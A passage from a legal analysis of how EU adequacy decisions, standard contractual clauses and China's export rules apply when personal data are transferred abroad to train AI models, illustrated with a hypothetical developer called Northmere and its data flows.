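More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, as Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the frontier developers that have certified. Each certification covers only the subsidiaries and data the company has declared. Staff records, for instance, need a separate declaration.

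### The archive and the conversations under the framework

If Northmere Inc. has certified, the German forum company in flow (b) looks it up on the public list, checks that the entry covers the sale, and sends the archive. Transfer law does not require the company to assess American surveillance law or sign a contract with Northmere. The procedure would be the same for one hotel booking and for twenty years of posts by a million people, because Article 45 sets no threshold for volume or sensitivity.

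Northmere's own duties begin when the data arrive, and several of them bear on training:

- **Purpose.** It may not use the data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which someone originally collected them, or to which the person later agreed. If the new use is materially different but still compatible, it must first let people opt out.
- **Sensitive data.** It needs a person's express consent to use information about matters such as health, religion or sex life for a new purpose. It does not need consent for data that the person has manifestly made public.
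- **Access.** People can ask what the company holds about them and have it delete data that it has processed in breach of the principles. The company may refuse access if the burden would be disproportionate, or if it uses the data solely for research or statistics.
- **Onward transfer.** It may pass the data on only for limited, specified purposes, and only under a contract that requires the recipient to protect them as well as the framework does, whichever country the recipient is in.

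The rule on purpose is the one most likely to stop a training run. The European Commission's examples of compatible purposes are auditing, fraud prevention and other purposes a reasonable person would expect given the context. A woman who explained on the forum in 2014 how to adjust a bicycle's gears probably expected other cyclists to read her answer for years. It is much less clear that she expected an American company to buy it to train a commercial model. Northmere might argue that she posted in public and that processing posts in bulk is still a form of reading them. Neither the Commission nor the CJEU has said whether training is a compatible purpose.

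If training is incompatible with the forum's purpose, the framework forbids it even if users can opt out. If training is compatible with that purpose but materially different from it, Northmere has to offer the opt-out before it trains. Because Northmere has received user names but no e-mail addresses, in practice the forum company would have to write to its users.

The exception for public data helps Northmere with only some sensitive posts. Someone who wrote about his own depression under his own name has manifestly made it public, but he cannot do that for his brother, whose drinking he described in the same thread. Separating these two kinds of disclosure in a large archive would be a substantial project, and the principles do not require Northmere to show anyone that it has done so before training starts.

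According to the Commission, companies cannot use the framework to transfer information gathered for journalism or material from media archives. So if Northmere licensed the back catalogue of a German daily, the publisher would need another transfer tool for the personal data in it, even though Northmere had certified. European news publishers are natural suppliers of high-quality text, and Le Monde and Axel Springer have both signed deals with OpenAI, so the exclusion affects a kind of dataset that developers buy.

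In flow (c), Northmere Ireland sends conversations to its parent, and a certification by the parent covers them. The framework's rules on what the parent does next are more useful here. If Northmere Inc. lets the Kenyan contractor read the conversations, it makes an onward transfer to a processor, which the framework calls an agent. It must have a contract, make sure the contractor acts only on its instructions, and stop any unauthorised use it learns about. If the contractor mishandles the data, Northmere Inc. is liable unless it proves it was not responsible. If Northmere Inc. sold the conversations to another AI company, it would also have to tell users, let them object, and get their express consent for sensitive conversations.

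These duties apply only to data that Northmere receives in reliance on the framework. Its crawler's collection of pages in flow (a) probably involved no transfer, so Northmere's certification adds no protection for the people in those pages. One corpus could contain the same forum post twice, once from the crawl and once from the purchase, and the framework's principles would protect only the purchased copy.

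A certified developer thus has real obligations about the purposes for which it uses data, but it is the first to judge whether it meets them. The Department of Commerce checks that the privacy policy is available and that somebody answers complaints, but none of its routine checks involves looking at a training corpus. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and go to court, but it told the Commission that it has no power to inspect companies on site in privacy cases. Under Privacy Shield it took action in about 22 cases, many of them against companies that falsely claimed to be members. The FTC may be able to investigate a training run, but it has had little practice with such questions.

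### Latombe and the challenge over surveillance

In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, who had asked it to annul the decision. Nash divides Latombe's claims into complaints about the redress body, bulk surveillance and automated decisions.

After *Schrems II*, President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and the US government set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Latombe argued that the review court depended on the executive. The General Court found the review court's safeguards sufficient, partly because the attorney general has to consult a bipartisan oversight board before appointing its judges. The General Court also held that independent review of surveillance is enough even if it comes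 after the agencies have collected the data, and that the GDPR or American laws on areas such as credit and housing cover most of the important automated decisions.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. He objects to the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, the court's creation by executive order rather than statute, the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection, and the president's power to secretly update the permitted aims of bulk collection. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

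None of these grounds concerns what companies do with the data they receive. If Latombe wins, a German forum could no longer use the framework to sell its archive to Northmere, but only because an intelligence agency might read the posts. If he loses, the judgment will not settle whether Northmere may train on the posts.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the question of who supervises

The 2026 challenge does concern companies. On 29 June the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The European Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC as an independent authority whose commissioners the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, a description that is no longer true.

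The next day noyb, which Schrems founded, asked the Commission to repeal the decision in an orderly way. In its letter, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argues that the EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection while the US constitution now forbids it, so the conflict will outlast the current president. He wants transition periods because companies faced a "compliance cliff" when the two earlier decisions were struck down without any. He also believes the ruling undermines the review court and the oversight board.

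Civil society groups and academics also raised the point about the FTC in *The credibility of the EU's adequacy framework* (2026), a letter that EDRi published. They questioned whether the conditions behind the decision still exist. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the EDPB's chair asked the Commission to assess the effect of the ruling closely and to keep the regulators informed. She did not call the decision invalid.

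Officials on both sides replied at a November conference that Duball covered. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact, since the FTC still has the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. He added that a dispute reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and an arbitration panel have failed to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the assessment was continuing. She pointed out that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and leaves the other transfer tools intact.

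Greenstein is right about the FTC's powers but does not address the objection that the people using them can be dismissed by the wrong person. Whether this rules out an adequacy decision depends on how one reads Article 45. It tells the Commission to "take account of" independent regulators among other things, and the test in *Schrems I* covers the system as a whole, so one could argue that strong courts and complaint bodies make up for a weaker FTC. Max Noll rejects that reading in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026). He cites a 2010 judgment in which the CJEU required regulators to be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies, and he concludes that independence is a precondition for adequacy. The Commission's own text favours Noll, because it wrote in 2023 that an independent supervisor "should be in place".

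Noll thinks the president could restore the independence of the FTC's privacy work by executive order, as Biden did for the review court, although a later president could revoke the order. He and Schrems disagree about the review court itself. Noll thinks *Slaughter* does not affect limits that the executive imposes on itself, and *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (Propp and Swire, 2026) also defends the mechanism.

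Klingvall's distinction is less reassuring for training data than she meant it to be. The rule on purpose falls on the commercial side, so the FTC would have to act if a developer trained on data it had received for something else. Greenstein's ladder of complaints also depends on someone complaining. The woman who wrote about bicycle gears is unlikely to learn that her answer is in a corpus, so the FTC would probably have to open an investigation on its own initiative. The president, who may have strong views about American AI companies, can now remove its commissioners at will.

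Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) considers repeal by the Commission unlikely and identifies the Latombe appeal as the CJEU's next chance to strike the decision down. But that appeal may not settle the question about the FTC, because the General Court judged the decision on the facts of 2023. A new case, perhaps one starting with a complaint to a national regulator, could cover later events. Schrems has announced such a challenge but had not filed it by 19 November. Exporters may keep relying on the decision until the Commission repeals it or the CJEU invalidates it.

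### If the decision falls after training

Suppose Northmere buys the archive in 2026, trains a model on it in 2027, and the adequacy decision ends in 2028. The consequences depend partly on who ends it.

If the Commission repeals the adequacy decision, the repeal has no retroactive effect under Article 45. The sale in 2026 remains a lawful transfer, and exporters can use other tools from then on. If the CJEU invalidates the decision, past transfers are less secure, because EU courts normally treat an invalid act as invalid from the start unless they limit the effect of their ruling. However, the Commission notes that EU acts are presumed lawful and produce legal effects until a court annuls them or declares them invalid. A company that relied on a published decision in good faith would have a strong defence against a fine for what it did before the judgment.

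Neither *Schrems* judgment settled what American companies should do with data they had already received from the EU. The CJEU declared Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield invalid but did not order anyone to return or delete data. It could hardly have done so, because in both cases an Irish court had referred questions of law to it and the dispute itself stayed in Ireland. In *Schrems II*, the CJEU considered keeping Privacy Shield in effect temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but declined because the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations, such as explicit consent, would prevent one. The ruling therefore ended reliance on Privacy Shield immediately.

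Records already transferred may still cause legal problems after an adequacy decision is invalidated. In 2023 the Irish regulator ordered Meta to stop storing unlawfully transferred European data in the United States. That order concerned transfers made under standard contractual clauses after Privacy Shield had ended, but a regulator could try similar reasoning on a corpus that a developer keeps using after the adequacy decision it relied on is struck down.

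The framework's principles are clearer about stored data than the judgments are. A certified company promises to apply them for as long as it keeps the data, even if it leaves the framework. When it leaves, it must tell the Department of Commerce whether it will return, delete or keep the data. If it keeps the data, it must either confirm every year that it still applies the principles or protect the data by another approved means, such as a contract. If the department removes a company for persistent breaches, the company must return or delete the data it received. Companies make these promises under American law, so a judgment in Luxembourg would not release them, although it would be up to the FTC to enforce the promises.

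All of this concerns the archive, which the model has already been trained on by 2028, and neither Article 45 nor the framework's principles require Northmere to retrain. (Whether the weights still contain personal data is a separate question.) Withdrawal of an adequacy decision is therefore a weaker threat to a developer than to most exporters and importers. An airline needs new passenger data every day, so losing its transfer tool hurts it immediately, whereas Northmere needed the archive only once. The loss would hurt Northmere more in flow (c), where it wants new conversations every month, but it would still keep the benefit of the data it received before the judgment.

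### Why the tool is still worth having

The most obvious argument for adequacy decisions is that they lower costs. Freshfields reports that an expert group advising the Commission has called exporters' own assessments of foreign law "burdensome, costly and time-consuming". An adequacy decision replaces thousands of these assessments of the same country with one. Freshfields also puts the gain in digital trade from an adequacy decision at up to 14%. Cheaper transfers would also help smaller developers, who cannot afford a transfer lawyer for every dataset.

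The reasoning is also public. The Commission explains its decision on the United States in more than 200 numbered paragraphs and annexes the principles and the US agencies' commitments. When the Supreme Court changed the FTC's position, Schrems and the EDPB could point to the exact passage that had become false. Nobody outside the two companies could do that with a private assessment in the forum company's files.

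Adequacy has also changed foreign law, which few contracts between companies can do. The US government issued Executive Order 14086 because it wanted a new adequacy decision after the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield. The order's limits on intelligence agencies protect Europeans' data whichever transfer tool an exporter uses. These protections are fragile because a president can revoke the order at any time. President Trump has already dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that the General Court gave weight to, and Nash noted in November 2025 that the board no longer had a quorum.

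In principle the Commission could use the same leverage over training. Article 45 allows it to approve a single sector, and in the US decision it reserved the right to attach further conditions to transfers. It could, for example, require certified companies to declare whether they train models on the data they receive, and to give people an effective way to object before training begins. Those conditions would have to serve Article 45's aim of securing protection equivalent to the EU's. The Commission could not use an adequacy decision to demand more of a laboratory in California than the GDPR requires of one in Paris, and EU regulators are still working out what the GDPR requires for training.

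## Standard contractual clauses applied to training and fine-tuning data

An exporter that cannot use an adequacy decision usually signs a contract. Companies sending data to Kenya cannot use one, and neither could the German forum company if Northmere Inc. had not joined the Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission's Q&A page *New Standard Contractual Clauses* cites a 2019 survey in which 88% of respondents named standard contractual clauses as their main transfer tool. The clauses are still used for most transfers outside adequacy decisions, according to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026). When the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, it upheld the clauses but made exporters responsible for checking that the clauses work in each destination.

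Unlike an adequacy decision, a contract names a recipient and a purpose, so the seller of a training corpus can specify what the buyer may do with it.

### Four modules

The current text is an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). The parties pick the modules that match their roles and delete the rest:

- Module One is for a controller that sends data to another controller.
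- Module Two is for a controller that sends data to a processor, such as a Dutch company whose staff records go to a personnel service in India.
- Module Three is for a processor that sends data to its own subcontractor, or sub-processor.
- Module Four is for a processor in Europe that sends data to the foreign controller that hired it.

Flow (b), the sale of the forum's archive, needs Module One, because the forum company and Northmere Inc. are separate controllers. So does flow (c), in which Northmere Ireland hands conversations to its parent for training. If the parent also hosts the chatbot on its subsidiary's instructions, the two companies can sign Module Two for the hosting and Module One for the training, which at least makes them separate the two uses on paper. The Kenyan labelling contractor in flow (e) signs Module Two. (The EU clauses do not govern the Beijing recordings in flow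 (d), for which China has a standard contract of its own.)

Module Four would apply to the French firm that crawls the web on Northmere Inc.'s instructions. The Commission gives the similar example of a Belgian institute that gathers survey data for a Tunisian university. The module imposes few obligations because processors have few independent duties under the GDPR. It does not limit the importer's purposes, storage or onward transfers, or require the importer to submit to a European regulator. The parties must assess the destination's laws only if the European processor combines its client's data with data it has collected in the EU. Read literally, this means no assessment is required when the processor only crawls. The contract with the French firm therefore does little to limit what Northmere does with the corpus.

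Companies may fill in the annexes of any module and add safeguards that do not contradict the clauses, but they need a national regulator's approval to change the wording. The clauses are also available only where the GDPR does not already apply to the importer's processing, and it may already apply to processing by many frontier developers.

### What the buyer may do with a corpus

Under Module One, Northmere Inc. may use the archive only for the purpose that the parties set out in an annex. For any other purpose, it needs the prior consent of the person concerned, unless it needs the data for a legal claim or to protect someone's vital interests. This is stricter than the Data Privacy Framework, which lets a company use data for a compatible purpose without asking for consent.

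But the parties write the purpose themselves. If they put "training AI models" in the annex, Northmere may use the archive for a chatbot this year and a voice model in 2028. The forum company could insist on one named model, and it has a reason to be specific because the GDPR requires it to justify the sale. In flow (c) the two parties belong to one group, so neither has a commercial reason to draft the purpose narrowly.

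The same problem affects storage. The importer may keep the data no longer than the purpose requires, and must then erase or anonymise it, including any backups. A footnote specifies that anonymisation must be irreversible and leave nobody able to identify the person. The annex must state a retention period or the criteria for one. If the purpose is to train successive models, Northmere could keep the archive indefinitely without breaking the clause, because there is always a next model. A period of twelve months, or one that ends with a particular training run, would set a definite limit.

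Module One also limits the data to what the purpose requires. A model does not need user names to learn how to adjust a bicycle's gears, so the forum company should probably remove them before the sale.

Northmere Inc. may pass the archive to another company outside the EU if that company also signs the clauses. Otherwise it needs an alternative such as an adequacy decision that covers the recipient, a binding contract with the same level of protection, or the data subject's explicit consent after a warning about the risks. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, so a developer could argue that it may copy a corpus to its cloud provider without meeting these conditions. That argument is weak because the Commission's answers apply the rule to sharing with "another entity".

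Importers have had a wider choice of model clauses for onward transfers since November 2026, when the EDPB welcomed the Commission's decision to accept two further sets, one from the Council of Europe and one from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. The EDPB's *Statement 3/2026 on use of other model clauses* (2026) adds practical guidance. A labelling firm in Latin America that already uses the Ibero-American set could benefit.

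### Who can check and who can sue

Module Two lets the exporter audit the importer, on its premises if necessary, at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of a breach. Module One gives the exporter no such right, so the forum company could not demand to see Northmere's corpus, filters or training logs unless it had negotiated an extra term. Northmere has to keep documentation, but under the clauses only the regulator is entitled to see it.

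On paper, that regulator has more power than the FTC. Under Clause 13, the importer submits to the authority that supervises the exporter and agrees to answer its enquiries, accept audits and carry out its measures. For flow (b) this would be a German authority, and for flow (c) Ireland's Data Protection Commission. However, the authority does not sign the contract, and individuals cannot enforce Clause 13. If Northmere Inc. refused an audit, the regulator would have to put pressure on the exporter, typically by ordering it to stop sending data. After a one-off sale, that order would have no effect because the data would already have been sent.

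Individuals can enforce most of the rest even though they did not sign the clauses. The woman who wrote about bicycle gears could sue Northmere Inc. in the courts of the country where she lives, complain to her national regulator, or have a non-profit organisation act for her. She can ask for a free copy of the signed clauses, with business secrets blacked out, to see what Northmere said it wanted her posts for. Northmere must deal with her requests within a month, or three months in complex cases.

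Her right to erasure is narrower. Northmere must delete her posts if it has processed them in breach of the clauses protecting her, or if she withdraws the consent on which it relied. Under Module One she can object only to direct marketing, so if the forum company sold the archive on the basis of its legitimate interest, she cannot use the contract to opt out of training. She can still object to the forum company under the GDPR, but Northmere will already have a copy. Northmere must also tell people who it is and what categories of data it holds. If that would take disproportionate effort, as it might with a million user names and no addresses, it can publish a notice instead.

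Each party must compensate the other party and individuals for damage it causes by breaching the clauses, including non-financial damage to individuals. If both parties are responsible, the individual can claim the full sum from either. The Commission does not allow a liability cap in the surrounding commercial contract to weaken these rules. Data Protection Report's *Points to note on the European Commission's Questions and Answers* (2022) called unlimited liability between the parties controversial and predicted that exporters would cite it heavily in negotiations. Unlimited liability would help a forum company less than that suggests, because the company would first have to find out what Northmere had done, without a right to inspect.

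### Deletion after training

An exporter may end the contract if the importer commits a substantial or persistent breach, does not comply with a binding decision of a court or regulator, or does not return to compliance within a month of a suspension. The importer must then immediately return or delete the data "in its entirety", along with any copies, as the exporter chooses, and certify any deletion. Northmere could do this for the archive itself, though it would have to find the raw files, the cleaned versions, the versions converted into numbers for the model to read, and the backups.

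Model weights are different because training does not store each post in a separate place. Every batch adjusts the same weights, and nobody can identify which ones hold a particular post.

On the narrowest reading of the clause, Northmere can comply by deleting the files and keep using the model. The wording gives this reading some support, because it covers personal data "transferred" to the importer and copies of those data, and a weight is not a copy in the ordinary sense. The reading is much less convincing if the model can recite a forum post word for word with the author's name, because anyone could then recover from the model data that Northmere had certified as deleted. Northmere could train the model further to stop it reciting the post, or add a filter to block it, but neither would prove that nothing remained. To be certain of removing the archive's influence, Northmere would have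 to retrain without the archive, starting from weights that predate the model's first exposure to it.

The cost of that depends on when the data was used in training. For a fine-tuning set, Northmere could return to the weights it saved after pre-training and repeat the later steps. For data in the pre-training corpus, it would have to repeat the whole run, which would cost vastly more than a forum archive. The Commission's decision does not mention trained models. The duty to delete can apply to weights only if they contain personal data, and whether they do is disputed.

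The forum company could reduce the uncertainty by adding terms that require Northmere to record which models were trained on the archive, to keep the earlier weights, and to leave the archive out of its next training run if the contract ends for breach. A term in Northmere's favour would be riskier. If the sale contract stated that deletion never extends to trained models, and a court later decided that Clause 16 covers weights, the term would contradict the clauses, which prevail over any other agreement between the parties.

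### The transfer impact assessment

The clauses cannot bind a foreign government. In Clause 14 the parties therefore promise that they have no reason to believe that the destination's laws and practices will prevent the importer from keeping its word. They must document the assessment behind this promise and show it to the regulator on request. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) divide the exporter's work into six steps:

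1. Map the transfers, and check that the data do not go beyond what the purpose requires.
2. Identify the transfer tool.
3. Assess whether law or practice in the destination undermines that tool.
4. Adopt supplementary measures if it does.
5. Complete any formalities those measures involve.
6. Repeat the assessment at suitable intervals.

The third step is the transfer impact assessment. The exporter considers the purpose, the sector, the type and format of the data, whether the importer stores the data or only views them remotely, and every other company in the chain. It then examines whether public authorities can obtain the data beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. If they can, the exporter may stop the transfer, add protective measures, or proceed on the ground that the authorities do not in practice apply the law allowing such access to this kind of data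 and importer.

The last option requires a detailed report that the exporter's legal representative endorses, based on evidence that others can check, such as court cases and reports by oversight bodies. Northmere's assurance that it has never received a government request can support the report but is not enough on its own. Exporters cannot treat the exercise as a formality, because the Irish regulator fined TikTok in 2025 for failing to show that European data were adequately protected when staff in China accessed them.

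The EDPB's worked example concerns Section 702, the American surveillance provision that the CJEU found disproportionate in 2020. Section 702 covers "electronic communication service providers", and the EDPB notes that exporters may be unsure whether their importer is one. A company that runs a chatbot seems more likely to qualify than one that has only bought an archive. Compared with archived posts about bicycles, private conversations are also of more interest to an intelligence agency. The assessment for flow (c) is therefore harder than the one for flow (b).

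For now, the forum company can adopt the Commission's analysis of American surveillance law instead of writing its own, because Executive Order 14086 protects data sent under any transfer tool. But this makes the clauses a poor fallback for the adequacy decision. If the CJEU annulled the decision because of American surveillance, the same judgment would remove the basis for exporters' assessments under the clauses.

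### Why encryption rarely helps

Where a disproportionate surveillance law applies to the transfer, extra promises from the importer are not enough by themselves, and the exporter normally needs a technical measure that keeps the authorities from reading the data. The EDPB examines seven use cases and finds an effective measure for the first five but none for the last two, which are the closest to AI training.

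| EDPB use case | Effective measure? | Applied to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypted storage with the keys kept in Europe | Yes | Northmere could store the archive but not train on it |
| 2. Pseudonymised data | Yes, if the foreign authorities cannot re-identify anyone | Seldom achievable with free text |
| 3. Encryption while the data travel | Yes, against interception on the way | No help once Northmere decrypts the data |
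| 4. A recipient whom local law shields, such as a doctor or lawyer | Yes | Developers and labelling firms have no such privilege |
| 5. Data split between processors in different countries | Yes | Far too slow for a frontier model |
| 6. A processor that must read the data | None | Flow (e), and any rented computers that train on readable text |
| 7. A company that reads the data for business purposes, often in the same group | None | Flow (c), and by the same logic flow (b) |

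Developers encrypt their corpora in transit and in storage. The EDPB states that these measures, even together, are not sufficient protection if the importer needs readable data and holds the keys. American companies subject to Section 702 must hand over data in their "possession, custody or control", and the EDPB says this obligation may extend to the keys.

Pseudonymisation means replacing the details that identify people and keeping the list that links them back. The forum company could replace every user name with a random number, but if the forum is still online, anyone can paste a sentence from the archive into a search engine and find its author. The EDPB expects the exporter to consider what the foreign authorities may already know, and warns that facts about a person's health, work or location can identify someone without a name. Chatbot conversations are not public, but users include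 many such facts in them. If Northmere Ireland removed them all, the conversations would lose much of their value for training.

Splitting the data is impractical. Cryptographic methods let several computers calculate jointly on fragments that none of them can read, but they greatly increase the computing and the traffic between machines, and pre-training already strains the capacity for both.

### Risk and confidential computing

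Industry groups objected to the EDPB's draft of November 2020. The German digital association Bitkom (2020) asked the EDPB to follow the GDPR's risk-based model more explicitly. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2020) argued that the draft made transfers between controllers completely impossible, because a controller cannot use data for its own purposes without access to them. This objection applies directly to training, which requires access to the data.

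The final version was a compromise. Use cases 6 and 7 stayed, but they apply only where problematic legislation reaches the transfer in practice, and the exporter may proceed if it can document that the legislation does not. This approach is only partly risk-based. The forum company may show that American agencies do not collect data of this kind from companies like Northmere, but it may not concede that they might and then argue that posts about bicycles are harmless. On that point the EDPB's text is close to the position of noyb, which insists that suspending a transfer is an obligation, not an option, once the exporter cannot guarantee adequate protection.

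Confidential computing is a more interesting reply for training. The data stay encrypted until they enter a sealed area of a chip, which decrypts them, runs an approved program and keeps even the machine's operator out. In principle, Northmere could train on the archive without its engineers being able to read any post, with someone in Europe holding the keys and releasing them only to chips running the approved program. In use case 6, the EDPB leaves open the possibility that future technology might let a processor do its work without readable data. It does not do so in use case 7, where the importer uses the data for its own purposes.

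The idea would work better for flow (b) than for flow (c), because the forum company is independent of Northmere and could keep the keys or give them to a European trustee. Northmere Ireland belongs to the American parent, and an American court might decide that the parent controls its subsidiary's keys. In both cases the exporter would have to trust the chip maker, and the finished weights would still leave the sealed area with whatever the model had memorised. Confidential computing would not help with flow (e), because a person in Nairobi has to read the conversation.

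### Importers that the GDPR already covers

Article 1 of the Commission's decision restricts the clauses to importers whose processing is not subject to the GDPR. The Commission explains that for importers whose processing is subject to it, the clauses would duplicate, and in places contradict, duties they already have. The EDPB nevertheless treats sending data to those importers as a transfer, so it requires a transfer tool.

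Frontier developers are likely to fall into this gap. In flow (c), the GDPR probably applies to Northmere Inc.'s training on its European users' conversations, and if it does, Northmere Ireland cannot use Module One. Flow (b) is less clear because most people in the archive are not Northmere's customers. The forum company would have to resolve a contested point about another company's business before it knew which contract to sign. The clauses best fit the Kenyan contractor in flow (e), which has no office or customers of its own in Europe and resembles the Indian personnel service in the Commission's example.

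The Commission has promised an additional set of clauses for these importers. Data Protection Report noted in 2022 that companies had no guidance for the interim, and in mid-2026, five years after the main set, the Commission's page still listed the additional one as in development. Transferring data without a transfer tool risks a fine, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber for a period in which it had dropped the clauses. Signing the existing clauses anyway would give people enforceable promises, but it contradicts Article 1, so the exporter could not be sure that a regulator would accept it. Northmere's surest course for flow (c) is to certify under the Data Privacy Framework, which it can join even if the GDPR applies to it. If the CJEU struck down the framework before the new clauses arrived, the group would have only slower alternatives.

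### Slower and narrower routes

One alternative is binding corporate rules, a privacy code that a group of companies adopts and regulators approve. They could cover flow (c) but not a sale to an outsider. Groups of processors have a separate kind, on which the EDPB adopted final recommendations in November 2026. Existing holders must update their rules to match by their 2028 annual update. Outsourcing groups use these codes, and in October 2026 the EDPB gave opinions on those of HCL Tech, a technology services group. They may not help with labelling. Bird & Bird's *Latest Updates to EU Processor Binding Corporate Rules (BCR-Ps)* criticised the draft recommendations because processor rules would not cover data that an outside controller sends straight to a group member outside the EU. On that approach, if the Kenyan contractor belonged to such a group, Northmere Ireland would still have to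 sign the clauses before giving it a login.

Certification became usable in April 2026, when the EDPB's Opinion 15/2026 approved the Europrivacy scheme as a transfer tool. According to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*, the importer must also sign binding commitments to protect people's rights and cooperate with European regulators, and no data may move until the importer holds the certificate. This order is an advantage for training because an outside assessor examines the importer before it receives the corpus, whereas under Module One any check comes afterwards.

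Companies can also draft their own clauses and have a national regulator authorise them. In January, the EDPB (2026) set out a cooperation procedure that covers both these clauses and standard clauses that national regulators adopt themselves. An industry group that wanted terms on retraining or retention of weights could try this route without waiting for the Commission.

The EDPB warns that the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, must not become the rule. One exception allows a transfer for a company's compelling legitimate interests, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. A one-time sale of an archive covering a million forum users does not qualify because it concerns too many people. Monthly deliveries of conversations do not qualify because they are repetitive and also concern too many people.

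### Flow (e) from signing to breach

Suppose Northmere Ireland hires the Kenyan contractor to rate chatbot replies. Before signing Module Two, it assesses Kenyan law and practice and makes reasonable efforts to confirm that the contractor can protect the data. The annexes identify the parties and describe the people whose data is transferred, including users and anyone they write about. They also state that the purpose is rating replies, set a retention period, and list specific security measures, such as letting raters see conversations only on locked-down screens and preventing them from copying the text. Because users mention illnesses and religion, the parties must also agree on extra protection for sensitive data. They choose Irish courts and name the Irish regulator as supervisor.

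The contractor may act only on Northmere Ireland's documented instructions. It may give staff access only as far as the work strictly requires, and it must bind everyone with access to confidentiality. To subcontract, it needs Northmere Ireland's specific permission, or it must add the subcontractor to an agreed list and leave Northmere Ireland time to object. The subcontractor must accept the same duties in writing. In its answers on the related clauses for use inside Europe, the Commission says that a processor must name its subcontractors, not just list their categories. This would be laborious for a platform that relies on thousands of freelancers, if each counts as a sub-processor.

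In a busy month, the contractor sends part of the work to a firm in Uganda without telling Northmere Ireland. One of that firm's raters photographs a conversation in which a woman in Lyon described her sister's illness, and posts the picture online.

The contractor must notify Northmere Ireland without undue delay after learning of the leak, and take steps to limit the harm. As controller, Northmere Ireland then normally has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the regulator, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The company must suspend the transfer until the contractor complies again, and it may end the contract if the breach is substantial. The contractor would then have to delete or return every conversation. Deletion is realistic because the contractor has only read the data, not trained a model on them.

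The user and her sister can both claim compensation, since the conversation contains personal data about each of them. Under Clause 12 they have two defendants:

- Northmere Ireland is liable for the damage that the contractor or its subcontractor caused, even if its own conduct was faultless.
- The contractor is liable for its own breaches and those of the Ugandan firm, and cannot blame that firm to escape.

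They can sue either or both companies in a French court. They cannot sue over the missing permission for the subcontractor, because individuals cannot enforce that part of Clause 9, but they can rely on the security duties and the limits on onward transfer. If Northmere Ireland pays, it can recover the contractor's share, and the contractor can pursue the Ugandan firm under their own contract. How much Northmere Ireland recovers will depend on whether a labelling firm with thin margins has the money or insurance to pay.

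Northmere Inc. has not signed any contract in this chain, so it owes nothing under the clauses, even if its engineers wrote the rating instructions and its models were trained on the ratings. The two women could bring a claim against it only under the GDPR, by showing that it helped decide why and how the raters used the conversations.

The result changes if Northmere Inc. receives the conversations first, under Module One, and hires the contractor itself. Northmere Inc. is then liable to the two women and cannot avoid liability by blaming its processor, while Northmere Ireland is liable only for damage it is responsible for. A French court could still hear the claim against the American parent, but if the parent refused to pay, the women would have to get an American court to enforce the judgment.

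## China's export rules for personal and important data

Chinese law, rather than any of the European tools, governs flow (d), in which Northmere wants to bring a Beijing company's recordings of local speakers to the United States. It restricts the export of personal information and important data, a category that the GDPR lacks. Important data is data on certain fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. It need not concern any identifiable person. Other data may leave China freely.

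The rules are based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the export system. English translations often call the exporter a "data processor", but the Chinese term refers to an organisation that decides for itself how to use data, so it is closer to the GDPR's controller.

### Three routes and their thresholds

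An exporter may need one of three kinds of clearance. In a security assessment, the CAC reviews the export and decides before any data leave. Under the standard contract, the exporter signs the CAC's fixed text with the foreign recipient, writes an assessment of the impact on the people concerned, and files both with the provincial office within ten working days after the contract takes effect. The data may leave once the contract is in force, so the regulator may not see the papers until the recipient has the data. Certification, the newest route, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Law Experts' *How to Comply with China's Cross‑border Data Transfer Rules in 2026* (2026). A professional body certifies either the exporter or the recipient, and a certified multinational group can move data internally without signing a contract with each subsidiary.

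The CAC set the current thresholds in March 2024, in its *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024). They replaced stricter ones. Under the original rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), a company that handled information on a million people needed an assessment to export even one person's record. Exporters now count only the people whose information they send abroad:

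| What the exporter sends abroad | Route |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Personal information, if the exporter operates critical infrastructure | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
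| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |

The count restarts each 1 January, and the exporter counts each person once, however many records it sends. The CAC bars exporters from splitting a dataset to stay below the assessment threshold. Critical-infrastructure operators are organisations that the authorities have designated in fields such as energy, telecommunications, transport and finance.

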